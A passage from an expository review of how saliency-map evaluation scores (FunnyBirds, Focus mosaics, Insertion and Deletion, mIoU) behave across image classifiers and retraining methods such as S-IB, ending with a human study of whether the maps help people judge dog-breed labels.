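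GradCAM's coarse grid probably lowers its score, since the parts are fairly small. On the transformer, its target sensitivity is at chance level, so its maps barely reflect which species the user asks about.

The single deletion scores are low for both methods. On the ResNet-50, the scores of 0.59 and 0.55 correspond to rank correlations of only 0.18 and 0.10. Even the best of the 24 combinations of method and network, RISE on the ViT-B/16, scores 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. Hesse and colleagues conclude either that existing methods often find the important areas but can't reliably measure how important each one is, or that a saliency map is too simple a description of the classifier.

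The design of the dataset may contribute to this. The 50 species use only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts. If the tail is missing, the chance that another species shares the other four parts is about 15%, and it is lower for any other missing part. A classifier that had learned the species perfectly could therefore usually identify a bird with any one part missing. The measured order then depends on how the logit changes when a part is removed, even though the classifier doesn't strictly need that part.

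On real photographs, *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* reports the opposite order for a ResNet-50. GradCAM has a higher mIoU than Integrated Gradients, largely because the Integrated Gradients maps are nearly blank. Integrated Gradients has the higher mAP on CUB-200, consistent with FunnyBirds, but GradCAM has the higher mAP on Oxford-IIIT Pet and Stanford Dogs. This is a counterexample to the idea that mask overlap ranks methods by faithfulness, but it covers only two methods and one shared backbone, so it can't show how often the two rankings disagree.

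A similar reversal has occurred with real photographs. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) proposes a saliency method and compares it with GradCAM, GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM on a ConvNeXt-Base. The new method had the best Insertion and Deletion scores on both CUB-200 and Oxford-IIIT Pet, but ScoreCAM had the best mIoU on both.

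### Mosaics of photographs

A mosaic test gets a partly known answer from real photographs. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, join four photographs in a 2×2 grid. Two show the target class, such as cats, and two show other classes. They compute the saliency map for the target class on the whole mosaic, and the Focus score is the share of positive saliency that falls in the target tiles:

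Focus = positive saliency in the two target tiles / positive saliency in the whole mosaic

A map unrelated to the classes scores 0.5 on average, because the target tiles fill half of the mosaic. The score doesn't depend on where the saliency falls within a tile, so it requires no object masks, and a map that marks only a cat's ear can score as well as one that covers the whole cat.

Arias-Duart and colleagues tested three of the six methods on three networks and four datasets. These are some of the mean scores:

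| | GradCAM | GradCAM++ | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, dogs and cats | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18, dogs and cats | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The order is the same in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. The scores also depend on the network's training, as they should. When Arias-Duart and colleagues replaced VGG16's weights with random numbers, GradCAM's score on the dogs and cats fell from 0.94 to 0.49.

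GradCAM++ probably loses points because it ignores negative gradients and because its wider blobs can spill into the wrong tiles.

Integrated Gradients does far worse here than on FunnyBirds. Part of the reason may be that Focus discards negative values. If the pixels in a wrong tile have values of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, they add up to zero, but Focus counts the positive half as misplaced saliency. FunnyBirds adds up signed values within each part, so they cancel. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hesse and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients with absolute values, and it still averaged 0.75 on the ResNet-50, ahead of GradCAM's 0.69. The size of the target also matters, because a tile is large enough for GradCAM's coarse grid but a beak often isn't.

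### What a mosaic guarantees

Each tile is an unedited photograph with a known label. Apart from the borders between tiles, nothing in the mosaic should be unfamiliar to the network, although it receives four photographs at once. Arias-Duart and colleagues' main assumption is that the evidence for a class lies only in that class's tiles. The construction can't guarantee this, and they show where it fails. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, some of the saliency for "peacock" falls on the round patch on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. If the network responds to that patch, the map is right and the Focus score wrongly penalises it.

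This is a serious problem for fine-grained datasets. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built one set of mosaics from tabby cats and sports cars and another from two similar dog breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. Scores were much lower for the dogs. They also measured whether the saliency methods ranked in the same order on different mosaics, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. With a ResNet-50, the statistic was 0.88 for the cats and cars but only 0.25 for the mountain dogs.

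A mosaic of two sparrow species would probably have the same problem. Streaked plumage raises the logits of both species, so a faithful map for one would mark all four tiles.

Fresz and colleagues also use negative saliency, which should fall in the tiles of the other classes. They add measures such as specificity, the share of saliency in those other tiles that is negative. No method did well on all the measures. They note that a map with a single marked pixel in a target tile gets a perfect Focus score, so the test is a sanity check rather than a full measure of quality. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also object that mosaics test where saliency falls but not whether its amounts are right.

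A stricter design by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, which Fresz and colleagues describe, guarantees that the assumption holds. It gives the network a separate output for each tile and prevents information from passing between tiles, so saliency outside an output's tile is certainly an error. However, the test no longer uses an ordinary classifier.

### Do results on drawn birds carry over?

FunnyBirds also needs a specially trained classifier. The training set includes birds with missing parts, such as the beak, which avoids the usual objection that removal tests use images unlike those the classifier was trained on. But this training may also make the classifier rely on more parts than it otherwise would. The test can't be run on an existing CUB-200 classifier either, because nobody can remove parts from photographed birds as cleanly.

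Removing one part at a time can also understate a part's importance. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one may hardly change the logit, so both look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each part as if it acted alone, which may not be true of the real network. They argue that any explanation has to simplify, and that most saliency maps also give each feature a separate importance. This simplification is fair for comparing saliency maps, but it makes the "ground truth" an approximation.

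The birds are also much simpler than real ones. They differ in interchangeable parts such as tails, whereas real sparrows differ in faint streaks and shades. Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a controlled laboratory experiment and concede that it doesn't fully represent natural images. They tried real background images and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. They argue that the test is useful as long as methods do poorly even on these simple birds, and they recommend also testing on natural photographs. A method that can't explain a classifier of synthetic birds deserves little trust with photographs, but a high score on this test doesn't show that a method can handle photographs.

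The rankings are less certain to transfer to real photographs. Hesse and colleagues think their findings carry over because several agree with earlier work on real data. Stronger evidence comes from a later paper by the same researchers, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which ranks 23 methods on ImageNet networks. Like FunnyBirds, it deletes one region at a time while avoiding images unfamiliar to the network, and it finds that Integrated Gradients can surpass CAM methods. This supports the FunnyBirds ranking on real photographs, though both tests rely on single deletions and may share the same weaknesses.

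*Tell me why* (2025) used FunnyBirds to test networks with built-in explanations, partly because CUB-200 marks each body part with only a point, so testers have to guess the part's extent with a box of fixed size. The paper also notes that the original FunnyBirds study tested only one network of the kind that explains its predictions by comparing images with learned examples. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) used the part masks to check whether each learned example in such a network stands for a single combination of bird parts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used FunnyBirds alongside pixel-removal tests to evaluate a saliency method based on named features such as "yellow beak".

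Miró-Nicolau and colleagues praise the removal design for tying the ground truth to the model's behaviour, but note that the original version works only for colour images. They extended it to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) created a synthetic medical imaging dataset in which they control how visible attributes determine the diagnosis. They are more cautious than Hesse and colleagues about applying synthetic results to real images. Because the drawn nodules aren't medically realistic, they warn that results about particular attributes don't apply directly to real scans.

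## When retraining raises overlap, does faithfulness follow?

Some researchers try to improve saliency maps by changing the classifier instead of the saliency method. They add a term to the training loss that is meant to concentrate the maps on the object, then compare the retrained classifier's maps with those of an ordinary one. If overlap scores track faithfulness, a retrained classifier with better overlap should also do better on tests that involve the classifier itself, usually Insertion and Deletion.

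### Insertion and Deletion step by step

Both tests need a photograph, its saliency map and the classifier's probability for one class. Deletion works like this:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least salient.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fill value, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Run the classifier on the altered photograph and record the probability.
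4. Replace the next few per cent, and continue until no original pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels replaced. The score is the area under this curve.

Insertion starts from an image of only the fill and restores the original pixels in the same order, most salient first. With a good map, the probability should rise early in Insertion and fall sharply early in Deletion.

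Here is a made-up example with steps of 25%:

| Share of pixels restored or removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Deletion | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.21 |

The step size affects both scores. With steps of 50%, the same map and classifier get an Insertion score of 0.55 and a Deletion score of 0.25. Two papers can therefore report different scores for identical maps.

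The fill value also affects faithfulness scores. Black pixels hide a white gull's feathers but barely change a crow. They can also leave a gull-shaped hole whose outline the classifier may recognise. Akter and colleagues warn that the replacement values, the regions and the order of removal can change the outcome, and that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data. They treat the scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as a definitive measure of an explanation's quality.

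Unfamiliar images are a bigger problem when the comparison involves two classifiers. If both maps explain the same classifier, the same weaknesses at least affect both. A retrained classifier may be better at classifying half-blank photographs, which changes its scores even if its maps are no more faithful.

### How S-IB changes the training

*Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* reports both kinds of score before and after retraining. S-IB doesn't use human masks. For each training photograph x, it computes a map R from the gradients of all the class probabilities p:

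R = Σ_c p_c × ∂p_c/∂x

This is the gradient of ½Σp_c², and that sum is large when the classifier puts most of its probability on one class. R therefore shows which pixels, if changed slightly, would make the probabilities more or less concentrated.

A small function turns R into a soft mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask splits both R and the photograph into a foreground and a background part. Training then minimises

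L = L_ce + L_bg + γL_fg

L_ce is the ordinary classification loss. L_bg is the variance of R in the background, so reducing it flattens the gradients there. HSIC measures statistical dependence, and L_fg is the negative HSIC between the foreground parts of R and the photograph, so minimising it makes the two more dependent. With the linear kernel that S-IB uses by default, HSIC only detects linear relationships. Because the loss contains gradients, training must compute gradients of gradients, which slows it down.

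"Foreground" here means the parts of the image that the classifier's output is already sensitive to. If a bird classifier starts out sensitive to water, nothing in the loss identifies the water as background.

The gradient can also be small because the classifier's response to the water has levelled off, so S-IB can improve a gradient map without changing what the classifier depends on.

### Gains with the ResNet-50

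These are the average changes, in percentage points, over CUB-200, Oxford-IIIT Pet and Stanford Dogs, calculated from the S-IB results. A positive change in Deletion is worse.

| | mIoU | mAP | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency | +0.02 | +0.68 | +3.02 | +0.86 |
| Guided Backpropagation | +0.03 | +0.55 | +3.33 | +0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.03 | +1.02 | +3.93 | +1.56 |
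| GradCAM | +1.04 | +1.82 | +7.09 | −0.52 |
| GradCAM++ | +0.88 | +0.82 | +7.28 | −0.60 |
| ScoreCAM | +0.89 | +1.47 | +7.50 | −0.61 |

The S-IB paper attributes the larger gains of the CAM methods to their closer dependence on the gradients that S-IB optimises. The results don't fit this explanation well. ScoreCAM uses no gradients and gains almost as much mIoU as GradCAM, while plain saliency, which is just a gradient, gains 0.02 points. On CIFAR-100, the order is reversed. Insertion rises by 84% to 96% for the gradient methods and by 12% to 13% for the CAM methods.

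The threshold is a simpler explanation for the mIoU column. The thresholded gradient maps are nearly blank before and after retraining, so their mIoU could hardly change. In mAP, which needs no threshold, the difference is much smaller, and Integrated Gradients gains more than GradCAM++.

ScoreCAM's gain is still good news for S-IB. It suggests that retraining changed the feature maps themselves and didn't just tidy up the gradients.

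On CUB-200 after retraining, the methods with higher overlap look more faithful on Insertion but less faithful on Deletion. The CAM methods have an mIoU of 54 to 55, compared with 39 to 41 for the gradient methods. They also score higher on Insertion, at about 70 compared with 37 to 51. On Deletion, where lower is better, they score 8.6 to 9.2, compared with 4.6 to 5.8 for the gradient methods. The maps' shapes probably contribute to this, since blobs tend to do well on Insertion and scattered dots on Deletion.

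In one case, GradCAM on the ViT-B/32 for CUB-200, worse-than-chance overlap does come with bad results on both tests. The overlap scores didn't show whether the network or GradCAM was to blame. If GradCAM were correctly marking background that the network used, revealing those pixels first should quickly raise the network's confidence. Instead, with ordinary training, GradCAM's Insertion score is 26.63, compared with 34.68 for plain saliency and 39.90 for Integrated Gradients. Its Deletion score is 15.88, compared with 4.35 and 3.28. GradCAM++ does slightly worse than GradCAM on both tests. Most of the fault therefore seems to lie with these maps rather than with the network.

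The S-IB paper also shows individual photographs. For a bird over water, Guided Backpropagation initially marks both the bird and its reflection, but the saliency on the reflection fades after retraining. For a Siamese cat, the saliency moves from the tail to the face, which the paper interprets as the loss of a shortcut. The later supplement cautions that its additional examples of this kind don't establish a general or causal effect. The cat's tail and face are both inside the object mask, so this shift might not change the overlap score.

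### Twelve pairs of classifiers

The S-IB results cover four backbones and three datasets, giving twelve pairs of ordinary and retrained classifiers. The table shows the change for each pair, averaged over seven maps, one from each of the six methods and one made directly from R.

| | mIoU | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CUB-200 | +0.50 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-18, Pet | +0.23 | +5.4 | +0.9 |
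| ResNet-18, Dogs | +0.10 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| ResNet-50, CUB-200 | +0.24 | +10.8 | −1.2 |
| ResNet-50, Pet | +0.78 | +4.9 | +2.3 |
| ResNet-50, Dogs | +0.41 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| DenseNet-121, CUB-200 | +0.46 | +14.4 | +1.0 |
| DenseNet-121, Pet | +0.14 | +5.7 | +1.6 |
| DenseNet-121, Dogs | +0.27 | +14.2 | +5.7 |
| ViT-B/32, CUB-200 | +0.26 | +4.7 | +1.2 |
| ViT-B/32, Pet | +0.30 | +3.4 | −0.5 |
| ViT-B/32, Dogs | +0.06 | +5.2 | +1.1 |

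Insertion improves in all twelve pairs, but Deletion gets worse in nine. mIoU rises most on Oxford-IIIT Pet with the ResNet-50, where Deletion gets worse for all seven maps.

Across the twelve pairs, larger gains in overlap don't come with larger gains on the perturbation tests. The rank correlation between the change in mIoU and the change in Insertion is −0.16, and for the change in Deletion it is −0.08. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but there is no sign of a strong one.

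Other tests on Oxford-IIIT Pet are more favourable. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the change in output when the photograph is disturbed, and it improved for six of the seven maps. Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the photograph changes slightly, and it improved for all seven. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, though, because a map that never changed would have perfect Sensitivity. Because the results are mixed, the supplement doesn't claim a uniform improvement in faithfulness.

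### A more confident classifier can change both scores

Insertion and Deletion both rose in nine of the twelve pairs. More faithful maps should raise Insertion and lower Deletion, but a classifier that became more confident on incomplete photographs would raise both.

In the example with steps of 25%, suppose retraining multiplies every probability by 1.25, so that the classifier's confidence in the complete photograph rises from 0.80 to 1. Insertion rises from 0.61 to 0.77 and Deletion from 0.21 to 0.27, even though the map ranks the pixels as before and each pixel has the same relative effect.

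The original text of the S-IB paper describes Deletion as largely stable and argues that the Insertion gains far outweigh the losses. But Deletion scores start much closer to zero, so comparing the changes in points understates the losses. For plain saliency on Stanford Dogs with DenseNet-121, Insertion rose by about a third, from 32.99 to 43.61, while Deletion more than doubled, from 5.21 to 11.60.

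Extra confidence can't explain all of the results. On CUB-200 with the ResNet-50, the CAM methods gained about 13 points of Insertion, and their Deletion scores improved by more than 3 points. On Stanford Dogs with the same backbone, all seven maps improved slightly on both tests. These are the best cases for S-IB, and they may reflect a real improvement in the maps, a change in the classifier that happens to suit both tests, or both.

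Using the ordinary classifier's maps to reveal pixels to the retrained classifier would help separate the effect of the new classifier from that of the new maps. For GradCAM on CUB-200, Insertion was 56.90 with ordinary training and 70.07 with S-IB. If the old maps scored 68 with the new classifier, about 11 of the 13 points would come from the classifier and only 2 from the new maps. If they scored 58, most of the gain would come from the new maps. Revealing pixels in random order would be another useful control, because any improvement there could not come from the saliency maps.

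One S-IB experiment comes close to such a control by replacing the mask M with a random one while training the ResNet-50 on CUB-200. Average Insertion rose from 48.5 to 51.7, compared with 59.2 for full S-IB. So about 30% of the gain appears even when training gets no useful information about where the foreground is. The remaining 70% depends on the mask, but the experiment doesn't show whether the maps or the classifier improved.

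### Gains of a few tenths of a point

With the ResNet-50, GradCAM's mIoU on CUB-200 rises by 0.38 points and its pixel accuracy by 0.32 points. In a 224×224 image, 0.32% is about 160 pixels, while a single cell of the ResNet's last layer covers 1,024, so a reader would have trouble seeing the difference between the two maps.

Training the same network twice can easily change a score by more than most of the S-IB gains in mIoU. The standard deviation in Hirano and colleagues' GradCAM trials was 2.6 points, several times the size of most of these gains, although those trials used a different network and a different IoU.

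The Insertion gain on CUB-200 with the ResNet-50 is better supported. S-IB was tried with other kernels and mask settings, and average Insertion stayed between 58.3 and 59.2 in every variant. The difference of almost 11 points from ordinary training is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, though what it shows about the maps is a separate question.

The average change in mIoU is positive in all twelve pairs. If the sign of each change were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. S-IB therefore probably does raise overlap a little, provided nobody chose the settings or stopping points by looking at these scores. The consistency is better evidence for the sign of the effect than for its size in any one table cell.

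The supplement gives p-values below 0.001 for the ResNet-50, but they come from comparing the results of the seven saliency maps. All seven come from the same two classifiers, and GradCAM, GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM use the same feature maps. If one of the classifiers happened to train unusually well, all seven results would shift together and the p-value would be tiny. The supplement describes these p-values as only descriptive and does not claim significance across training runs.

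Single entries can distort the averages as well:

- **Guided Backpropagation on CUB-200, ResNet-50.** Pixel accuracy rises from 77.38 to 78.41, while mIoU moves only from 38.82 to 38.83. The new mIoU is below the minimum of half the accuracy, 39.21. Both the paper's original table and the later supplement give these values.
- **Integrated Gradients on Stanford Dogs, ResNet-18.** After retraining, accuracy is 27.32 and mIoU is 13.59, just below the minimum of 13.66.
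- **Guided Backpropagation on CUB-200, ViT-B/32.** Its mAP rises by 11.10 points, from 57.83 to 68.93. Plain saliency, which should be practically the same method on this transformer, gains 0.71. On the other two datasets, the two methods' gains differ by at most 0.02 points.
- **GradCAM++ on Oxford-IIIT Pet, ViT-B/32.** Insertion rises by 13.00 points, compared with 2.01 for GradCAM. Without this entry, the average gain for that pair falls from 3.4 points to 1.8.

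These entries remain unexplained. They are a small part of the results, but the mAP entry alone raises the six methods' average gain on CUB-200 with the ViT-B/32 from about 0.5 to 2.3 points.

### How to test a small gain

A good test would compare the same photographs and repeat the training:

1. Choose one main comparison in advance, such as GradCAM's mIoU on CUB-200.
2. Train several pairs of classifiers, for example five. Within each pair, use the same random seed for the ordinary and the S-IB classifier, so that they start from the same weights and see the photographs in the same order.
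3. For every test photograph, subtract the ordinary classifier's score from the S-IB classifier's score.
4. Average these differences over the photographs to get one number per pair.
5. Test whether the average of those numbers differs from zero.

Suppose the five pairs give mIoU gains of 0.9, −0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. The mean is 0.38, the same as GradCAM's published gain, and the standard deviation is 0.43. The test statistic is

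t = 0.38 / (0.43/√5) ≈ 1.97

With five pairs, t would have to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.92, so the true gain could be zero. If the true effect and spread match these estimates, a study would need about a dozen pairs to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

Testing only over photographs would be misleading, because the resulting interval describes two particular classifiers and doesn't show what would happen if someone trained them again. If the gain varied across photographs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 5,794 test photographs would give an interval of ±0.26 around each pair's gain. The pair with a gain of 0.9 would then look decisive, even though another pair has a loss of 0.2.

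*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* gives an example from an experiment on reconstructing photographs from a network's features. For one trained network, the paper's method beat a rival on a measure of image similarity by 0.229 to 0.239 (95% interval over test images). In a separate evaluation with three training seeds, the average lead was 0.169. The method won both times, but the narrow interval was a poor guide to its lead in other training runs. The paper rightly reports variation across test images and variation across training runs separately.

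Step 1 matters because the S-IB overlap results cover six methods, three scores, three datasets and four backbones, which makes 216 comparisons. Even if retraining had no effect, about 11 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

### Better maps of brain tumours

Akter and colleagues ran a similar comparison on brain scans, repeating the training on different patients. Their retraining method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), compares Grad-CAM maps and doesn't use the tumour outlines. It computes one map for a scan and another for a cropped or flipped copy. Flipping a scan should flip its map, so CGC trains the network to make the transformed map of the original scan more similar to the map of the transformed scan than to the maps of other scans in the batch.

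They divided the 233 patients into five groups and trained on different combinations, always testing on patients the network hadn't seen. These are the averages over the five rounds:

| | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Most salient pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
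| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF resembles Deletion but removes whole regions. It divides the image into 70 patches of similar pixels, ranks them by average saliency and removes them one by one.

The maps moved towards the tumours by far more than any S-IB gain in mIoU. Yet Insertion improved, Deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Insertion and Deletion rose together, as in most of the S-IB pairs, so a more confident classifier could have produced both changes.

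The results for individual tumour types show another weakness of these tests. With ordinary training, meningiomas have an excellent Insertion score (0.96) and a very poor Deletion score (0.69). Pituitary tumours show the reverse, with 0.43 and 0.07. A network that tends to classify mostly empty scans as meningioma would produce this pattern, because the probability of meningioma would start high in Insertion and stay high in Deletion, regardless of the map. With only three classes, the network has to give at least one of them a probability of a third or more, even for a blank image. This is less of a problem with 200 bird species.

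The pituitary tumours also score differently on overlap and the removal tests. Their maps rarely peak inside the tumour, but with ordinary training they have the best Deletion and IROF scores of the three types. Comparing types is risky for the reason just given, but maps that mostly miss the tumour can evidently mark pixels that strongly affect the classifier's output.

The standard deviations over the five rounds are about 4 points for the most salient pixel and 0.07 for both Insertion and Deletion. The changes of 0.05 in Insertion and Deletion are therefore within the variation between patient groups. Both networks used the same groups, so comparing them within each round would be more informative than comparing their averages. Akter and colleagues used one random seed throughout and draw no statistical conclusions from small differences.

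They recommend separately measuring the property that the training targets, the overlap with the annotated region, and the classifier's reliance on the marked pixels. Their own study measures only the last two. It includes example maps for flipped scans but doesn't score how consistent the maps became, which is the property CGC was supposed to improve.

### A better map of the same classifier

Retraining always leaves open the possibility that the classifier changed. The adjoint inversion paper avoids this problem by freezing the classifier and changing only the map. Its author, Kaixiang Shu, also co-wrote the S-IB paper.

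The method takes the final feature maps one at a time and sends each back through the network to the pixels, much as a gradient travels. Small correctors adjust the signal's contrast and brightness at several points. Shu trains only these correctors, so that the resulting images add up to a reconstruction of the photograph. To make a saliency map, the method weights the same images by the classifier's weights for the chosen class and adds them up. A pixel's saliency is the magnitude of the sum at that pixel.

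A method that learns to reconstruct photographs could copy the photograph into the map. Much of the scene remains in both the images with positive weights and those with negative weights. On CUB-200 with a ConvNeXt-Base, 42.5% of each group's energy (the sum of squared pixel values) lies on the bird. When the method adds the two groups, much of the scene common to both cancels, and the bird's share of the energy rises to 72.2%.

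Shu compared these maps with GradCAM, GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM on the same ConvNeXt-Base. These are the overlap scores, in percent. "Peak" is the share of photographs whose most salient pixel lies on the animal.

| | CUB mIoU | CUB accuracy | CUB mAP | CUB peak | Pet mIoU | Pet accuracy | Pet mAP | Pet peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 40.1 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 29.4 | 65.3 | 42.2 | 37.9 |
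| GradCAM++ | 34.5 | 62.5 | 66.4 | 70.5 | 24.5 | 63.5 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| ScoreCAM | 57.6 | 69.8 | 64.7 | 54.4 | 47.0 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 40.9 |
| Adjoint inversion | 31.9 | 57.3 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 42.8 | 69.8 | 50.9 | 46.0 |

(The mIoU here probably covers the animal alone. Two of the Pet values are less than half of the pixel accuracy, which the two-class version doesn't allow.)

On CUB-200, adjoint inversion has the lowest mIoU and pixel accuracy of the four methods but the best results on both perturbation tests. Its Insertion score (higher is better) is 0.762, compared with 0.628 for the best CAM method, and its Deletion score (lower is better) is 0.164, compared with 0.409. It also does better on both tests on Oxford-IIIT Pet, scoring 0.817 compared with 0.746 on Insertion and 0.384 compared with 0.571 on Deletion.

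The adjoint inversion paper attributes the method's low mIoU to the kind of map it makes. CAM blobs cover broad areas of the animal, while adjoint inversion highlights edges and small details that matter to the classifier. The maps' shape may help on Deletion, where fine detail is an advantage, but blobs usually do better on Insertion, so it is harder to explain by shape alone why the method leads on both.

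The mAP and the position of the peak both favour adjoint inversion, as do Insertion and Deletion. The overlap scores that disagree are those that use a threshold and are highest when the map fills the whole animal. On CUB-200, mIoU alone would rank the best of the four maps last.

The comparison has no error margins and covers only one backbone and one test procedure. The backbone can make a large difference. ScoreCAM's Deletion score on CUB-200 is 0.426 with this ConvNeXt-Base, compared with 0.120 for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the S-IB results. The fill values or step sizes may also differ, but this gap is larger than any change in Deletion that S-IB produced.

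## Do the scores predict whether maps help people? A study on Stanford Dogs

Neither mask scores nor tests such as Insertion and Deletion involve the people who look at saliency maps. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured whether maps help people judge a classifier's answers and whether localisation scores predict how well people do.

### Accepting or rejecting a breed

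Each participant saw a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the classifier's confidence, such as "91% basset", and had to decide whether the label was right. Before each question they saw a short definition of the predicted class and three typical photographs of it. The participants were 320 lay people recruited online, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs. Each of them worked with one kind of support throughout:

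- **Confidence only:** no further explanation.
- **GradCAM:** a saliency map for the predicted label.
- **Extremal Perturbation (EP):** a map from a search for the small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest confidence.
- **Salient-object detection (SOD):** a map from a separate network that marks the most prominent object without consulting the classifier.
- **Nearest neighbours (3-NN):** the three training photographs of the predicted class that look most similar to the ResNet-34.

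SOD is a valuable control, because its maps often cover the whole dog and should match an object mask well.

Participants answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 without. Ten of the 40 were attention checks, and Nguyen and colleagues excluded anyone in the dog experiment who got fewer than eight right. They also removed photographs of dogs that the classifier had labelled as something other than a dog, because anyone could reject those labels. The other 30 questions came from a set of 450 photographs per dataset. The classifier labelled 150 of these correctly and 150 incorrectly. The last 150 were adversarial images, altered with slight noise that made the classifier give a wrong answer.

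Of the six methods in the S-IB comparison, these participants used only GradCAM. Nguyen and colleagues tried plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in a pilot study but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

### Dogs and everyday objects

These are the accuracies in percent. The "usual mix" columns are estimates for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, on which the classifier is right much more often than on the test set. Some are calculated here from the accuracies and image shares in the appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*.

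| | Dogs, test set | ImageNet, test set | Dogs, usual mix | ImageNet, usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 61.7 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 84.8 |
| GradCAM | 60.6 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 88.8 |
| EP | 56.7 | 73.9 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| SOD | 61.7 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 86.9 |
| 3-NN | 57.2 | 76.1 | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| Classifier alone | | | 81.1 | 80.8 |

People shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or SOD on the ImageNet test set. On Stanford Dogs, people shown nearest neighbours or EP did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score.

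The GradCAM group was 1.1 points less accurate on the dogs than the confidence-only group, but the difference isn't significant. There were 30 people in the GradCAM group and 35 in the confidence-only group, and individual accuracies varied by about 10 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to +4 points. The study can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from GradCAM.

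The test set also makes these accuracies hard to interpret. Two thirds of its labels are wrong, so someone who rejected every label would score 66.7%, more than any of the five groups managed on the dogs. A group's accuracy depends heavily on how readily its members accept labels. It helps to look at right and wrong labels separately, here for the unaltered dog photographs:

| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap, in points |
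|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 17 |
| GradCAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 17 |
| EP | 79.0% | 67.5% | 12 |
| SOD | 71.2% | 53.8% | 17 |
| 3-NN | 79.6% | 67.0% | 13 |

People with GradCAM maps accepted slightly more labels, both right and wrong, but were no better at telling them apart. EP and nearest neighbours increased acceptance of wrong labels more than of right ones. People with SOD maps rejected more labels, which helped them only when the label was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues think they did so because the maps looked poor.

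In the usual mix, 82.5% of the dog labels are right, so people who readily accept labels will usually be correct. This is probably why GradCAM is 3 points ahead of the confidence score alone in that column, even though it is slightly behind on the test set.

The "classifier alone" row is for a rule that accepts a label when the classifier's confidence is at least 0.50 for dogs or 0.55 for ImageNet. On the dogs, only the nearest-neighbour group beats this rule, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the human estimates leave out photographs with confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. The classifier's figure includes these photographs, which are about a fifth of the dogs. On the photographs that the human estimates cover, accepting every label with a confidence of 0.4 or more would be right for 84.6% of the dogs, better than all five groups. The same 0.4 threshold would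 score 83.1% on ImageNet, where all five groups beat it.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people do worse on dogs because most know little about breeds. Their data support this only weakly. With the confidence score alone, participants were 61.9% accurate on breeds they said they knew and 61.6% accurate on the others. With GradCAM, they were 60.8% and 60.3% accurate. But whether people say they know a breed is a poor measure of whether they can tell it from a similar one.

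### Do localisation scores predict human accuracy?

Nguyen and colleagues compared human accuracy with three scores based on bounding boxes: the IoU between the thresholded map and the box, the pointing game, and weakly supervised localisation, which counts hits much as MaxBoxAcc does. They computed the scores for GradCAM and EP on the 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset.

For GradCAM on ImageNet, human accuracy correlated with IoU at 0.22, with weakly supervised localisation at 0.15 and with the pointing game at 0.21. A correlation of 0.22 means IoU accounts for about 5% of the variation in human accuracy between photographs. For GradCAM on dogs and for EP on both datasets, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the map barely overlapped the box.

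These correlations are calculated across photographs, separately for each method. They indicate whether people do better on the photographs where GradCAM overlaps the box well. With only two methods, we can't tell whether a method with a higher average overlap helps people more, because a correlation computed from two points is always +1 or −1 unless the points tie.

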